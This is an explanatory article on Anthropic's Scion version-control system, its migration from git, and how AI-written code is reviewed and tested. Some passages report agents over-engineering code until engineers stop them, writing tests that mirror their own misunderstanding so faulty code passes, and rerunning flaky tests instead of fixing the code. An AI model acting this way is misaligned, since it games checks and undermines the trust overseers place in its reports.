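Scion therefore builds indexes from the changesets, which Anthropic calls derived data. In *Anthropic's Scion is heavily inspired by Mononoke* (sunshowers, 2026), Paharia reproduces the company's explanation beside an account, written in 2022, of the same technique in Meta's server. Scion computes every kind of derived data with one general method. The value for a changeset c depends on c itself and on the values for its parents, p₁ to pₖ:

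D(c) = F(c, D(p₁), …, D(pₖ))

For folder listings, F takes the parent's listings and replaces the entries for the files that changed. In the example, that produces the same seven listings git would have written. Scion still does this work, but it can accept the change before the work is finished.

Git can't postpone this work because a commit contains the hash of its root listing, so the listing must be built first. In Meta's system, the listing instead points to the changeset that introduced it, so the server can record the change first and build the listing later.

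Line-by-line authorship, which programmers call blame, works similarly. Suppose the file with the 30-second wait has 200 lines and someone changes the wait to 60 seconds. The parent's blame data already gives the last author of each line. The server compares the two versions of the file, assigns the changed line to the new changeset, and keeps the other 199 attributions.

Without an index of each file's history, git works backwards through the repository's history to find the commits that changed a file. Paharia says that Meta's blame index made the work depend on the number of commits that touched the file, instead of the number in the repository. For a file changed by 40 commits in a repository with a million, that means 40 steps instead of up to a million. Scion also keeps an index of each path's history.

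Another index helps find the last version that two lines of work share. At 30,000 merges a day, work that started from the main branch a week ago is now 210,000 changesets behind it, too many to retrace one at a time. Scion uses skip lists, which add links that jump far back through the history. If the jumps double in length (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), a server can cover the same distance in about 18 steps.

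Anthropic has often added indexes as the system has grown, for example to detect copied files and to search for files by path. Clients receive only the answers, so the team can change how an index works without updating the software on every machine. For each index, the team can also choose whether to compute values as changes arrive or wait until someone needs them.

### When an index falls behind

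An index computed after the merge can lag behind the main branch. At 30,000 merges a day, an index that is five minutes late is missing about 100 changesets. When someone asks who wrote a line in the newest version, the server has to compute the missing values first, make the user wait for them, or answer from an older version and risk being wrong.

The lag doesn't endanger the code, because the changesets and file contents are already stored. The server can rebuild a lost or damaged index from them.

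A late folder index causes more trouble than a late blame index, because a machine can't check out files until it has a list of them. Anthropic says that new changesets are "available everywhere, instantly". A machine that already has the parent version can apply the changeset's short list directly, but one starting from nothing also needs the folder listings.

The recursive method also limits how long an index update can take, since each value depends on the one before it. If a server took four seconds per changeset, 30,000 changesets would take 120,000 seconds, but a day has only 86,400, so the index would fall further behind every day. To keep up, the server would have to process several changesets together or skip versions that nobody requests.

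### Commits and merges on the server

The Scion client looks after local edits, the working copy and a limited cache, and leaves commits, merges and history to the server.

When the agent in the example commits, its client sends the new contents of the three files to the server, which stores them and creates the changeset. When the change is ready to merge, the server rebases it, which means re-creating it as if the agent had started from the latest version of the main branch.

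The lists of changed files make most rebases easy. Suppose the agent started an hour ago, and 1,250 other changes have merged since. If each touched three files, the server compares at most 3,750 paths with the agent's three. If none match, it can reuse the agent's entries with a new parent. If both sides changed the same file, it has to compare the contents, as git does.

The server must then move the main branch to the new changeset without overwriting anyone else's merge. The position of a branch is one row in Spanner, Google's distributed database, according to Park's *gitai* (2026), which compares Scion with an open-source imitation. Scion updates the row with an operation called compare-and-swap:

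1. A server reads the row and finds that the main branch is at changeset A.
2. It creates changeset B, with A as the parent.
3. It instructs the database to change the row from A to B, but only if the row still contains A.
4. If another server has moved the branch in the meantime, the update fails and the server starts again from the new position.

Servers can do most of the work in parallel, but only one can update the row at a time. If each successful attempt took 50 milliseconds, one branch could accept 20 changes a second, or about 1.7 million a day. That is far more than Anthropic's 30,000, although merges cluster in working hours and every failed attempt wastes some work.

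The open-source imitation, also called gitai, shows how much this competition can matter. Its developer, Federico Elia, had 50 agents send 250 changes to one branch. Only 99 got in when the server handled each change separately, compared with 200 when it combined waiting changes into a single update, though the slowest 1% then took 12.7 seconds instead of 9.9. These figures don't carry over to Scion, because gitai still stores its code in git repositories and the test ran on a laptop. However, Scion's servers also compete to update a single main branch.

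Anthropic discourages developers from creating branches and tags, apart from the main branch and those for releases. Park's *Anthropic Scion* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean, explains that the company regards any state that all servers must agree on as a future scaling problem. If each of 30,000 daily changes had its own named branch, the servers would have to keep track of all those names. Unfinished work doesn't need a named branch because its changeset already has an identifier.

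Other programs can send the server any query that the client uses. A test job can get one configuration file, or a list of what changed since yesterday, without a checkout. Datadog, which kept git, also found this approach useful.

Central control also lets Scion set permissions for individual directories. In git, anyone who can clone a repository can normally read everything in it. Scion's server handles each request separately, so it can give an agent the code for one product but not another. This is useful for a company that runs many agents and may not want all of them to see all the code.

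Dividing the work between client and server this way isn't new. Typesanitizer, the Databricks engineer, says clients and servers aren't equals in any huge monorepo, even one that uses git, and considers this part of Scion's design obvious. Scion goes further than most git setups because its clients can't take over the server's job.

### Storage without a full copy

No Scion server holds a complete copy of the repository. Spanner stores the metadata, such as the positions of branches, and blob storage holds the file contents. Newman thinks the blob storage is probably Google Cloud Storage. Both are existing commercial services, so Anthropic's seven engineers didn't have to write software to protect data when disks fail or to keep updates in the same order on distant machines.

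Scion avoids the worst problem with the git mirrors, which was that each mirror had to copy every merge. It records each merge once in its database. The database makes its own copies, but Anthropic can add servers to handle more reads without adding more copies.

Scion also has no packfiles. A Scion server can send a stored file as it is, and nobody has to schedule the regular repacking that git repositories need.

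An earlier attempt at Google shows why this benefit would have been hard to get while keeping git's clients. According to Cursor, Shawn Pearce, an engineer on Google's version control team, put git's objects in a hash table spread over many machines. Most operations were fast enough, but git's protocol requires packfiles however the server stores its data, and cloning was so slow that Google dropped the design. Anthropic wrote both the client and the server, so it could change the protocol.

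Scion appears to store each version of a file in full, in compressed form, so it uses more space than packfiles would. The extra space probably matters little. If 30,000 changes a day each add three files of 10 kilobytes, the repository grows by 0.9 gigabytes a day, or about 330 gigabytes a year.

### Caches and partial checkouts

Central storage would still be slow if every test machine had to fetch every file from it. According to Park, the Scion client therefore first tries to get data from a background program on its own machine, then from a cache shared by machines in the same region, and finally from the Scion servers.

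Hashes make these caches simple to run. The contents at an address never change, so a cached copy stays correct for its address. When the agent's three edits merge, the new contents get new addresses and the other 999,997 files keep their old ones. Even after an hour with 1,250 merges of three files each, more than 99.6% of the files in a machine's cache would still be current.

Anthropic runs 25 million checkouts a day. If each one requested 1,000 objects, there would be 25 billion requests a day, or about 290,000 a second. If the local program supplied 95% of those objects and the regional cache supplied 95% of the rest, only about 720 requests a second would reach the servers. The object count and success rates are only examples. A newly started machine has an empty local cache, so the benefit depends on how many jobs each machine runs before it shuts down.

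Machines also avoid downloading most of the repository. Scion normally uses either a sparse checkout or a virtualized one. In Scion, a sparse checkout limits what is downloaded as well as which files are on disk. In a virtualized checkout, all the files appear to be on disk, but the client fetches each file's contents only when a program opens it, so there is no need to know in advance which directories a job will use.

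Suppose a test opens 2,000 files out of a million. If the compressed working copy is 25 gigabytes, the average file is 25 kilobytes and the test needs 50 megabytes. Twenty-five million such tests a day would fetch 1.25 petabytes, most of which nearby caches could supply. Fetching full copies would take 625 petabytes. Savings on this scale would help explain how Anthropic could cut checkout times from minutes to seconds.

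Virtualized checkouts suit jobs that read a small part of the code. A program that searches every file for a word would trigger a million downloads, so it is better to run the search on a server. Anthropic built a code search system alongside Scion. A job that opens many files one after another may also have to wait repeatedly, as it would with git's partial clones. The waits are short when the files are in a nearby cache.

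### What Anthropic gave up

According to InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026), Scion gives up offline independence in exchange for less local data and shared infrastructure. Without a connection, a user can still edit files already on the machine, but can't commit, merge or look up history. In a virtualized checkout, even opening a file may fail if nobody has opened it there before.

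The Scion engineer replied on Hacker News that Claude is the heaviest user and is always online. That is a good reason not to support offline work for agents, since an agent that loses its connection to Claude would stop even if its source control worked offline. The argument is less convincing for the company's human programmers, who might want to work on a plane, but they now account for a small part of the load.

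The reply doesn't cover failures of Scion itself. If Scion goes down while the network and Claude keep working, agents can still write code but have nowhere to commit it. At September's peak rate, an hour's outage would delay about 1,250 merges and a million test checkouts.

Git would not have protected all of this work either, because Anthropic's test machines already depended on mirrors, and many of the machines probably didn't have the full history. But a broken mirror affected only the jobs that used it, while a fault in Scion's database could affect everyone. If Scion's own code is in the monorepo, the engineers also need a copy elsewhere so they can fix Scion when it is down.

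Without full clones, Anthropic has to rely on the copies its storage services keep and on any separate backups it makes. Those services protect well against broken disks, but a faulty program with permission to delete data could do more damage when no other machine has the full history.

Willison's comparison with Subversion fits this dependence on a central server. Subversion can also accept a commit from someone whose copy is out of date if nobody else has changed the same files, which is much like Scion's easiest kind of rebase. But a Subversion repository normally sits on one server, whereas Scion spreads the repository over many machines. Scion can also use an index to look up who wrote each line, instead of fetching the file's past versions as Subversion's client does.

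## Building Scion and moving off git in five months

The published accounts of Anthropic's move from git don't include its start date or the date git stopped being the main system. The move took five months, so it must have begun by mid-May.

Some of the code is probably older than that. TechSpot reports that an early internal version of Claude Mythos Preview rewrote the ingestion pipeline, the program that copies the repository from git into Scion. Anthropic released the finished Mythos Preview on 7 April, and its staff had little reason to use an early version after that. The rewrite therefore probably happened by early April, and the original pipeline, written by hand, already existed by then.

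The five months may have run from about April to early September, or Anthropic may have started counting only once it had a prototype. If the engineers began in February and finished in September, the whole project took closer to eight months. The company says merges grew tenfold during the project, but that doesn't settle the question, because they grew roughly that much over either period. *刚刚，Anthropic 宣布弃用Git，统治编程20年的工具顶不住AI了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, reproduces a chart of weekly merges to the code of Scion and Antique themselves. The chart starts in January, which fits an early start, but its range may have been chosen to match the company's other chart.

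The change of review tool is the only part of the move with a public record. Anthropic's merge chart shows pull requests and Antique change requests overlapping for about seven weeks, from late May to mid-July. Both went into the same monorepo, whose main branch can have only one newest version. So the team must have built a way for Antique to merge changes into git at first, for the old pull request system to pass changes on to Scion, or both, though the accounts don't describe this.

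### Running two systems at once

To copy a repository from git to Scion, a pipeline has to turn each commit into a changeset. Given the two formats, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Take the oldest commit that Scion lacks and compare its folder listings with those of its first parent.
2. List the files that differ, and store any contents that Scion doesn't already have.
3. Write a changeset with that list and link it to the parent's changeset.
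4. Record which commit matches which changeset, so that references to old commits still work.

Once the pipeline has copied the history, it can keep running and copy each new merge seconds or minutes after git accepts it. The team can then try Scion on real work at little risk. Everyone still merges in git while some test jobs get their code from Scion, and those jobs go back to the mirrors if Scion fails.

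The dangerous step is letting the new system accept merges. If git and Scion both accepted merges independently, each would soon contain changes that the other lacked, and someone would have to reconcile two main branches. A team normally avoids this by pausing merges in the old system, waiting for the pipeline to copy the last few, and then allowing merges in the new one. The length of the pause depends on how far behind the pipeline is. At 17,000 merges a day, a ten-second pause delays about two merges, and an hour's pause delays about 700.

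It isn't clear from Anthropic's accounts whether it switched this way or moved everyone at once. The merge chart has no obvious gap except the "quiet week" at the end of July, so any pause was probably short or fell in that week. A week with few merges would have been a convenient time to switch, but that is only a guess.

It is also unclear whether a second pipeline copied changes from Scion back to git. Companies often do this as a precaution, so that programs that still depend on git can keep reading from it and the company can return to git if the new system fails. It takes extra work, because each copied change has to produce a valid git commit, including the folder listings that Scion puts off computing.

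### The hand-written pipeline and Claude's rewrite

According to Huxiu, Claude's version of the pipeline used one-twentieth of the memory of the engineers' version and ran four times as fast. (The Chinese wording could also mean five times as fast, but four is the more natural reading.) The engineers' version was a first version, which programmers often write quickly and improve later, so they might have made some of the same gains with a second attempt.

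The gain was still useful. Suppose the history has 500,000 commits and the old pipeline took two seconds for each. A full copy would take nearly 12 days, and about 29,000 new merges would arrive in that time at the May rate. At four times the speed, the copy would take three days. The team may also have to repeat the copy, because a mistake in how the pipeline records renamed files, for instance, could affect the whole history. With the faster version, they can fix a mistake and see the result the same week. Lower memory use helps too, since a job that needed 200 GB would need only 10 GB and could run on an ordinary machine.

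Work like this suits an AI model because a program can check the result. Every git commit contains a hash of its root listing, and that hash depends on every file in the version. A test can rebuild the listing from Scion's data and compute the hash again. If the hashes match, the files are identical, so nobody has to read the new code to know that it copied that version correctly. The old pipeline provides a second check, because the old and new pipelines should produce the same changesets from the same commits.

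Anthropic had used Claude for other rewrites where it could compare old and new code. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* describes how Jarred Sumner, a co-founder of Bun, used Claude Code to move Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work produced a million lines of code in less than two weeks. All of Bun's existing tests passed before the merge, but 19 faults appeared afterwards. Anthropic says it has fixed them all.

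Nineteen faults in a million lines is low for most software, but in a source control system even one could be serious if it lost or damaged code without anyone noticing. Passing the existing tests would not have been enough for Scion, and much of the system had no old version to work from. Git has nothing like Scion's regional caches, for example, so the engineers had to define correct behavior before Claude or anyone else could test for it.

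The accounts don't give Claude's share of Scion's code. It was probably high, since Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged across the company in May. Huxiu says that the seven engineers neither typed code nor reviewed what Claude wrote, but concentrated on understanding why it made each change. That can't be true of the whole project, because Huxiu also says that engineers wrote the first pipeline by hand, but it may be accurate for the later months.

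### Adversarial review, and when to ignore it

Anthropic used adversarial review throughout the company, including on Scion. One model writes code, and another model, or a fresh copy of the same one, looks for faults in it. The first model then fixes the faults or explains why they don't matter, and the process can repeat. A fresh copy hasn't seen the reasoning that led to the code, so it is less likely to accept its mistaken assumptions. Willison often has Claude and OpenAI's GPT models review each other's work, which may also catch mistakes that copies of one model would share.

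Reviews of this kind cost little compared with an engineer's time, so a team can run several. For example, Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic's Labs group, used hundreds of agents to move a program from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. The new version went through three rounds of adversarial review and a final check that it behaved the same way as the old one.

Anthropic calls the method "incredibly effective in many ways" but says it can be "myopic". Skilled engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of Scion to handle hypothetical problems, and Huxiu reports that the word they said most often to Claude was "no". Willison had the same experience with over-engineering in personal projects.

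This weakness follows from the task, because a model that has to find faults will usually find something, and it can describe a one-in-a-billion failure as convincingly as a daily one. The model that wrote the code can satisfy the reviewer by adding a safeguard, but that gives the next reviewer more code to criticise. Unless someone treats complexity as a drawback, the code keeps growing.

Two different files could in principle have the same hash, and Scion would then return the wrong one. With a typical 256-bit hash and ten billion stored files, the chance that any two match by accident is about 4 in 10⁵⁸, so comparing full contents on every write would slow the system down for no benefit. But with a merge every three seconds, two servers will often try to move the main branch at the same moment, and Scion needs its compare-and-swap step to deal with that.

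Both objections are logically sound, so an engineer has to weigh them by roughly how often each problem will occur and how much harm it will do. Claude can easily do the hash calculation when asked. But it was the engineers who noticed that a safeguard wasn't worth having, and Anthropic's account suggests that Claude did not do this reliably on its own.

### The performance results

Anthropic published several results for Scion, most of which compare it with the company's own git servers. Newman quotes the main ones:

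| Result | Compared with |
|---|---|
| 200 times less CPU and memory | Anthropic's earlier git mirrors |
| Checkouts about 100 times faster, in seconds instead of minutes | CI and research jobs under git |
| 25% gain in CPU capacity | CI before the change |

A 200-fold reduction means that if Anthropic had 300 equal mirrors, Scion's servers would need only as much CPU and memory as one and a half of them. The figure may leave out some of the work, because Spanner and blob storage do a good deal of Scion's computing on the cloud provider's machines, and the caches use memory on the machines that run the jobs. Anthropic hasn't given a comparison of total cost, which would include both.

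Caching probably explains much of the reduction. Huxiu reports that each level of cache serves more than 99% of the requests it receives. If a local and a regional cache each meet that rate, at most one request in 10,000 reaches the servers behind them. In the earlier example of 290,000 requests a second, at most 29 a second would reach Scion's servers.

At a hundred times the speed, a five-minute checkout takes three seconds, which is consistent with "seconds rather than minutes". The speedup also helps explain the CI result, because a test machine reserves its processors while it waits for code, and faster checkouts free them for other jobs. If a typical job held a machine for 12 minutes and spent three of them on the checkout, nearly a quarter of the machine's time would become available. TechSpot interprets Anthropic's phrase "25% CPU capacity win" to mean that a quarter of CI's capacity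 became free. It could also mean that the same machines can do 25% more work, in which case the original workload would need 20% less capacity.

The CI gain may save as much computing as the 200-fold gain, though it is proportionally much smaller. Suppose each of the 25 million daily checkouts belongs to a job that uses one processor core for five minutes. CI would then need about 87,000 cores, and a quarter of that is nearly 22,000. Three hundred mirrors with 64 cores each would have 19,200.

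Scion reportedly pulls (gets the latest changes) 25 times faster than git, runs status (lists local edits) 207 times faster, and creates a worktree (an extra working copy of the same repository) 84 times faster. The command with the largest speed-up does not necessarily save the most time. If status took four seconds under git, a 207-fold speed-up would save just under four seconds, but if creating a worktree took five minutes, an 84-fold speed-up would save almost all of that. Worktrees also matter more to agents, because several agents on one machine each need a separate copy to avoid overwriting one another's edits.

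Newman concludes that Scion outperforms git "by multiple orders of magnitude". That applies to Anthropic's workload and the mirrors it had. Datadog's improved mirrors would have been a stronger competitor, and git is already fast for small projects. Newman credits the result to Anthropic having one set of needs, so it could drop everything else git has to support, rather than to better programmers or an AI cleverer than git's developers.

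### Whether it used to take years

Anthropic says that a system like Scion would once have taken a company years and many more engineers. Newman agrees, and compares it with Google's move from Perforce, a commercial source control system, to its own Piper. Google's move took a larger team over four years and didn't include code review or code search. Seven people at Anthropic worked on Scion and all the related tools for five months, or about three person-years in total. Even a team of ten would have put in 40 person-years over four years.

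The count of seven leaves out the agents' work and that of engineers elsewhere in the company, who presumably had to adapt their own programs to Scion. In August, employees across the company directed an average of six hours of agent work for each hour of their own. If the team used agents at that rate, the agents' working time came to about 17 years. Anthropic hasn't said what the agents' work cost.

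Meta's record also supports the claim that such projects used to be slow. Around the start of 2012 the company, then called Facebook, predicted that its Subversion server, which had a git mirror, would soon hold engineers back. Two years later, Facebook (2014) described its move to Mercurial, an existing open-source system. At the time its engineers made thousands of commits a week, fewer than Anthropic merges in a day. Meta's engineers worked on a new server, Mononoke, in 2017 and 2018, and Meta's *Sapling* (2022) announced the public release of the company's own client. But these dates cover a decade of improvements, and a company can use a system long before it stops improving it.

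Estimates of how long a project would have taken are less reliable than records of time actually spent, such as Google's four years. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* discusses one such estimate from Asana, which makes work management software. Asana used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to remove an outdated testing system in two weeks, for about $12,000 in model and infrastructure costs. Its earlier plan called for at least five years and about $6 million, the cost of four engineers at $300,000 a year each. *The Pulse* accepts that the job was not simple but questions the estimate.

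However, Newman also says that Google faced greater challenges than Anthropic did. Newman's account shows one advantage Anthropic had, which was that the team could rent Scion's storage instead of building and testing it. Newman expects most custom software to be built this way for some time, with AI agents writing the system and established services storing the data and checking users' identities.

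Anthropic's users were also easier to move. Newman divides such a project into four phases, each of which would normally take many months: finding out what users need, designing and building the system, testing it at scale, and moving everyone over. Faster coding mostly shortens the building, but the other phases can shrink too when the main user is Claude. A team can give every agent new instructions on the same day, whereas thousands of programmers each have to learn the new system, and their habits and personal scripts depend on the old one.

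Heavy use also makes testing faster. With 25 million checkouts a day, a fault that affects one in a million will occur about 25 times a day, so engineers can find it within hours. At a company with 25,000 checkouts a day, the same fault would appear about once every 40 days. Heavy use helps less with faults that take a long time to develop, such as an index that becomes too large after two years. Such faults have had more than a decade to appear in Piper but only months in Scion.

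The team also had a proven design to follow, because sunshowers and colleagues had already built a very similar system at Meta and published its code. Google's four years are therefore too long an estimate of the time Anthropic would have needed without AI. AI made the project about five times as fast if seven engineers with the same advantages would otherwise have needed two years, or 2.4 times as fast if they would have needed one. Counting from a February start, those figures are about 3 and 1.5.

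## Reviewing and testing tens of thousands of changes a day

Scion can add a change to the main branch in a fraction of a second, but the tests for that change may take half an hour. Many companies handle this mismatch with a merge queue, which lines up finished changes and tests each one together with those ahead of it. A change joins the main branch only if the combined code passes. In the earlier example, a merge queue would have tested the 60-second wait together with the 45-second limit on the whole job. A good test would have failed, and the queue would have rejected the second change.

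GitHub merges hundreds of changes a day into its own monorepo through a merge queue (GitHub, 2024). The queue gathers pull requests into groups, builds and tests each group, and never moves the main branch to a version that fails. Before GitHub released the feature to all customers, the queue had handled more than 30,000 pull requests, as many as Anthropic merged on 9 September. It had also handled 4.5 million CI runs, about 150 for each pull request.

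### Why a merge queue fails at this rate

Anthropic hasn't published how long its tests take or how often a change breaks something, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a test run takes 30 minutes, 30,000 changes arrive evenly over the day, and each has a 0.5% chance of breaking something. Then 625 changes arrive during every test run, and a queue that tested them one at a time would finish 48 a day.

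The queue therefore has to test changes in batches, and a batch passes only if every change in it is sound. For a batch of 625, the chance is:

0.995⁶²⁵ ≈ 0.04

Only about two of the day's 48 batches would pass. A failing batch would contain about three bad changes on average, and while the queue split it into smaller groups to find them, another 625 changes would arrive every half hour. Smaller batches pass more often but carry fewer changes. If the queue tests one batch at a time and rejects a failing batch whole, the results are:

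| Changes in a batch | Chance that it passes | Merges a day, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% | 1,900 |
| 100 | 61% | 2,900 |
| 200 | 37% | 3,500 |
| 625 | 4% | 1,300 |

The best size is about 200. A queue like this could have handled Anthropic's average in May, but only a little more than a tenth of the September peak.

Some queues run many tests at once. They test each change on the assumption that those ahead of it will pass, and if one fails, they restart the tests for everything behind it. In this example, a bad change would arrive about every ten minutes, and each test takes thirty minutes. A change with 625 others ahead of it would again have only a 4% chance of avoiding a restart.

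A queue can also let changes to unrelated programs pass each other, which helps a lot in a monorepo, though less with code that hundreds of programs share. Anthropic's stated objection is only to queues with a global lock, which gives one change or batch at a time the sole right to alter the main branch. TechSpot reports that the company could not use such a queue effectively. Scion's compare-and-swap step also lets only one server at a time move the branch, but that takes milliseconds, whereas a queue may hold its lock for a whole test run. Separate queues for parts of the monorepo might still work. Anthropic's Claude Code team, whose code is in its own repository, still uses a merge queue.

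### Testing after the merge

Anthropic now relies more on tests that run after a change merges but before it is deployed. *Enabling a merge queue*, from the manual for the JavaScript monorepo tool Rush, describes merging without a queue as the optimistic strategy. It is much faster because two pull requests can build at the same time and merge in either order. But when the main branch breaks, everyone's work stops for hours or even days while someone undoes changes or merges a fix. The manual describes this as too disruptive for a busy monorepo.

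Anthropic has chosen it for a very busy one. Rush's estimate depends on how quickly support staff can make repairs, and at Anthropic agents can do much of that work. Anthropic says Claude already fixes most conflicts between changes quickly. Some are easy, such as when two authors add different lines in the same place. But if one author has changed the 30-second wait to 60 seconds and another has changed it to 20, Claude has to work out why each wanted the change, and a wrong guess may still pass the tests.

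At the same illustrative rate of 0.5%, 150 faulty changes would reach the main branch every day. Even if agents found and repaired each one within an hour, the branch would contain about six at any moment and would almost never be free of faults. But a program affected by only 1% of changes would be free of these faults about 94% of the time, so its owners could usually deploy a version that had passed its tests.

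This still takes a great deal of testing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that CI jobs grew 25-fold in six months. That is a doubling every five or six weeks, about as fast as weekday merges grew between late May and early September. If the two periods overlap, Anthropic doesn't seem to have handled the extra merges by testing each one much less. It limits the work with a service that selects the tests a change could affect. Its engineers patched this service three times before they found a lasting solution.

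Testing changes after they merge moves the risk from a change's author to everyone who uses the main branch. In a merge queue, a faulty change mostly delays its author and the changes behind it. Once it has merged, other people and agents can check out the faulty code before anyone finds the problem. An agent may then search its own work for a bug that came from somewhere else, or write code that depends on the faulty behavior. Undoing the change also gets harder with time, because an hour later there are 1,250 newer changes on top of it.

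Tests before deployment can still stop a fault in a product from reaching customers. Research code may not have a comparable step, since a researcher can start an experiment from a fresh checkout. The researcher will notice if the faulty code crashes, but an error in how a program scores a model is harder to spot. It could distort what the company believes about that model, including the results of safety tests. Anthropic hasn't said whether research jobs use only versions that have passed the later tests.

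### What is public about Antique and access control

Anthropic calls Antique a "code review surface" and, apart from a chart of its adoption, has published almost nothing about how it works. The chart shows that nearly every merge after mid-July went through Antique, but not whether a person approved or even opened each change. Anthropic's phrase "reviewed code" implies some kind of review but leaves open who or what does it.

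The company has said just as little about access control, mentioning only a "rich source control IAM system". IAM (identity and access management) means checking who is making a request and what they are allowed to do. In source control, that would normally cover who can read a directory, propose changes to it and approve them.

When agents write most of the code, the system also has to distinguish a person's approval from an agent's. The developer paddo reports in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026) that the Claude Code team never counts an agent's approval as a person's. Scion can set permissions for individual directories, so Anthropic could enforce a similar rule for sensitive parts of the monorepo, but it hasn't said whether it does.

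### Whether a person or a model reviews the code

Cat Wu told Willison in July that Claude reviews code in every repository at Anthropic. The company has not disclosed how many monorepo changes a person also reviews, or which changes require human review.

Reading the 30,401 changes merged on 9 September at ten minutes each would have taken about 5,070 hours. That is a full working day for more than 630 people, or about one in eight Anthropic employees, including those who don't write software. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, calls line-by-line review by people at this speed "incredibly difficult if not impossible". Most monorepo changes therefore probably merge without anyone but Claude reading every line.

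Waiting for human reviewers would also leave changes far behind the main branch. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that, before the company used AI reviewers, the median wait for a first review on its projects was often hours. At Anthropic's peak rate, a change that waited three hours for its first comment would fall 3,750 merges behind.

The Claude Code team has published much more about its process. Its repository is separate from the monorepo, so its rules may not apply there, but they are the best public guide to how Anthropic thinks about review. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. A typical change goes through these steps:

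1. Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent, which has not seen the first one's reasoning, reads the changed lines.
2. When the pull request opens, CI runs on several platforms. Agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on whether each reported bug is real. A separate review looks for security problems.
3. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge.
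4. The merge queue tests the change again with the latest main branch.
5. Anthropic's employees try the new version first, usually behind a switch that can turn the feature off. The team then releases it gradually and watches for problems.

Some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Paddo lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that control CI. Thariq Shihipar, another member of the team, gave Willison the example of Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), which has a designated owner.

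The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, and that person can be the author. This is a large departure from ordinary code review, in which a second person checks the change, partly because authors overlook their own mistakes.

Wu said the team took more than six months to get there. At first, people reviewed everything. Once Claude's reviews were catching every known problem in changes to certain files, the team stopped requiring human review for those files. After an incident, the team adds the responsible change to a set of test cases, and the automated reviewer must not get worse on that set. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it can test the reviewer only on faults that somebody has found.

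Agents now also do much of the work that follows a review. Osmani's *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026) reports that agents on this team commonly fix failed tests, respond to reviewers' comments and resolve conflicts. An author can come back to a pull request that an agent has already corrected. Agents can go back and forth for too long, however. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

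Code review also teaches the team how its software works. InfoQ reports that, according to the team, nobody has a complete mental model of Claude Code. That is normal for large programs, but people who read fewer changes will know less about each part, and they will need that knowledge most when Claude can't find a fault.

### The quality of agent-written code

Studies of public repositories found that agents' code was useful but often needed more work. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) covers over 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents on GitHub. The agents were often faster than people, but projects accepted their pull requests less often. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) examines 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them.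 Of those merged, 54.9% needed no further changes, which is a little under half of all 567.

Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, because maintainers sometimes reject good code they don't want and merge code with faults they haven't noticed. These studies are also dated, because the models Anthropic used in September 2026 were much better than those available in 2025.

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, where merged pull requests in the Claude Code repository more than doubled between June and September, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20%. So the team reverted about as many changes as before, or somewhat more, but kept far more.

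The figures count against the view that faster merging led to a large increase in broken code. They don't show how much of the result is due to the review process, because Anthropic released several stronger models in the same months. The revert rate also excludes faults that nobody finds or that the team fixes with a new change. Wilmers and colleagues' finding that engineers reverted agents' code and handwritten code at the same rate has the same weakness. For the monorepo as a whole, Anthropic hasn't published a revert rate, an incident rate or the average time a fault stays on the main branch.

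The quality of the tests matters more when fewer people read the code. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three kinds:

- An end-to-end test uses the whole program as a customer would. It could reveal that a job stops after 45 seconds while still waiting for a reply.
- A property test takes a rule that should always hold, such as "no request may wait longer than the job it belongs to", and tries thousands of generated inputs to break it.
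- A differential test gives the same inputs to an old and a new version and compares the results, which suits rewrites like the one that Claude did for Scion's pipeline.

These tests are useful partly because they don't depend entirely on the agent's idea of what could go wrong. An agent that misunderstands a task can write faulty code and then a small test that repeats the misunderstanding, so the code passes. A separate problem, Osmani warns, is that when a test sometimes fails for no reason, agents learn to rerun it instead of fixing the code.

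A separate AI grader can improve the result. In Anthropic's internal tests on producing structured files, a grader that compared Claude's work with a list of requirements raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. These files are easier to check than changes to a large program, though, because their requirements are explicit.

### Models checking models

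Paddo points out that all the AI reviewers in the Claude Code team's published process are versions of Claude. Suppose each reviewer misses one fault in five. If five reviewers made mistakes independently, they would all miss the same fault about once in 3,000 times. But if they share a blind spot, five reviewers catch no more faults of that kind than one would.

Paddo's own tests suggest that models do have such blind spots. Claude Opus attempted one change from a real codebase four times and failed the same two tests each time, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon always passed them. On another task, GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction in four runs, while Claude Sonnet never did so in 80. The models were writing code in these tests, but a reviewer that doesn't think of a requirement is unlikely to notice that it's missing.

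Paddo also asked models from other companies to review changes that Claude had already reviewed. Of 51 such reviews between 20 September and 27 October, 45 found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and 29 found a serious one. One bug made the program count a refund twice after a payment service timed out. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

The numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and some were in code that authors had added after Claude's review. Claude was also set to medium effort. The results weren't compared with a second review by Claude, so part of the benefit may have come from reviewing the code twice. Even so, adding a review by another developer's model is an inexpensive precaution. Anthropic may not want to send its code to a competitor, but it could run a model with freely available weights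 on its own machines.

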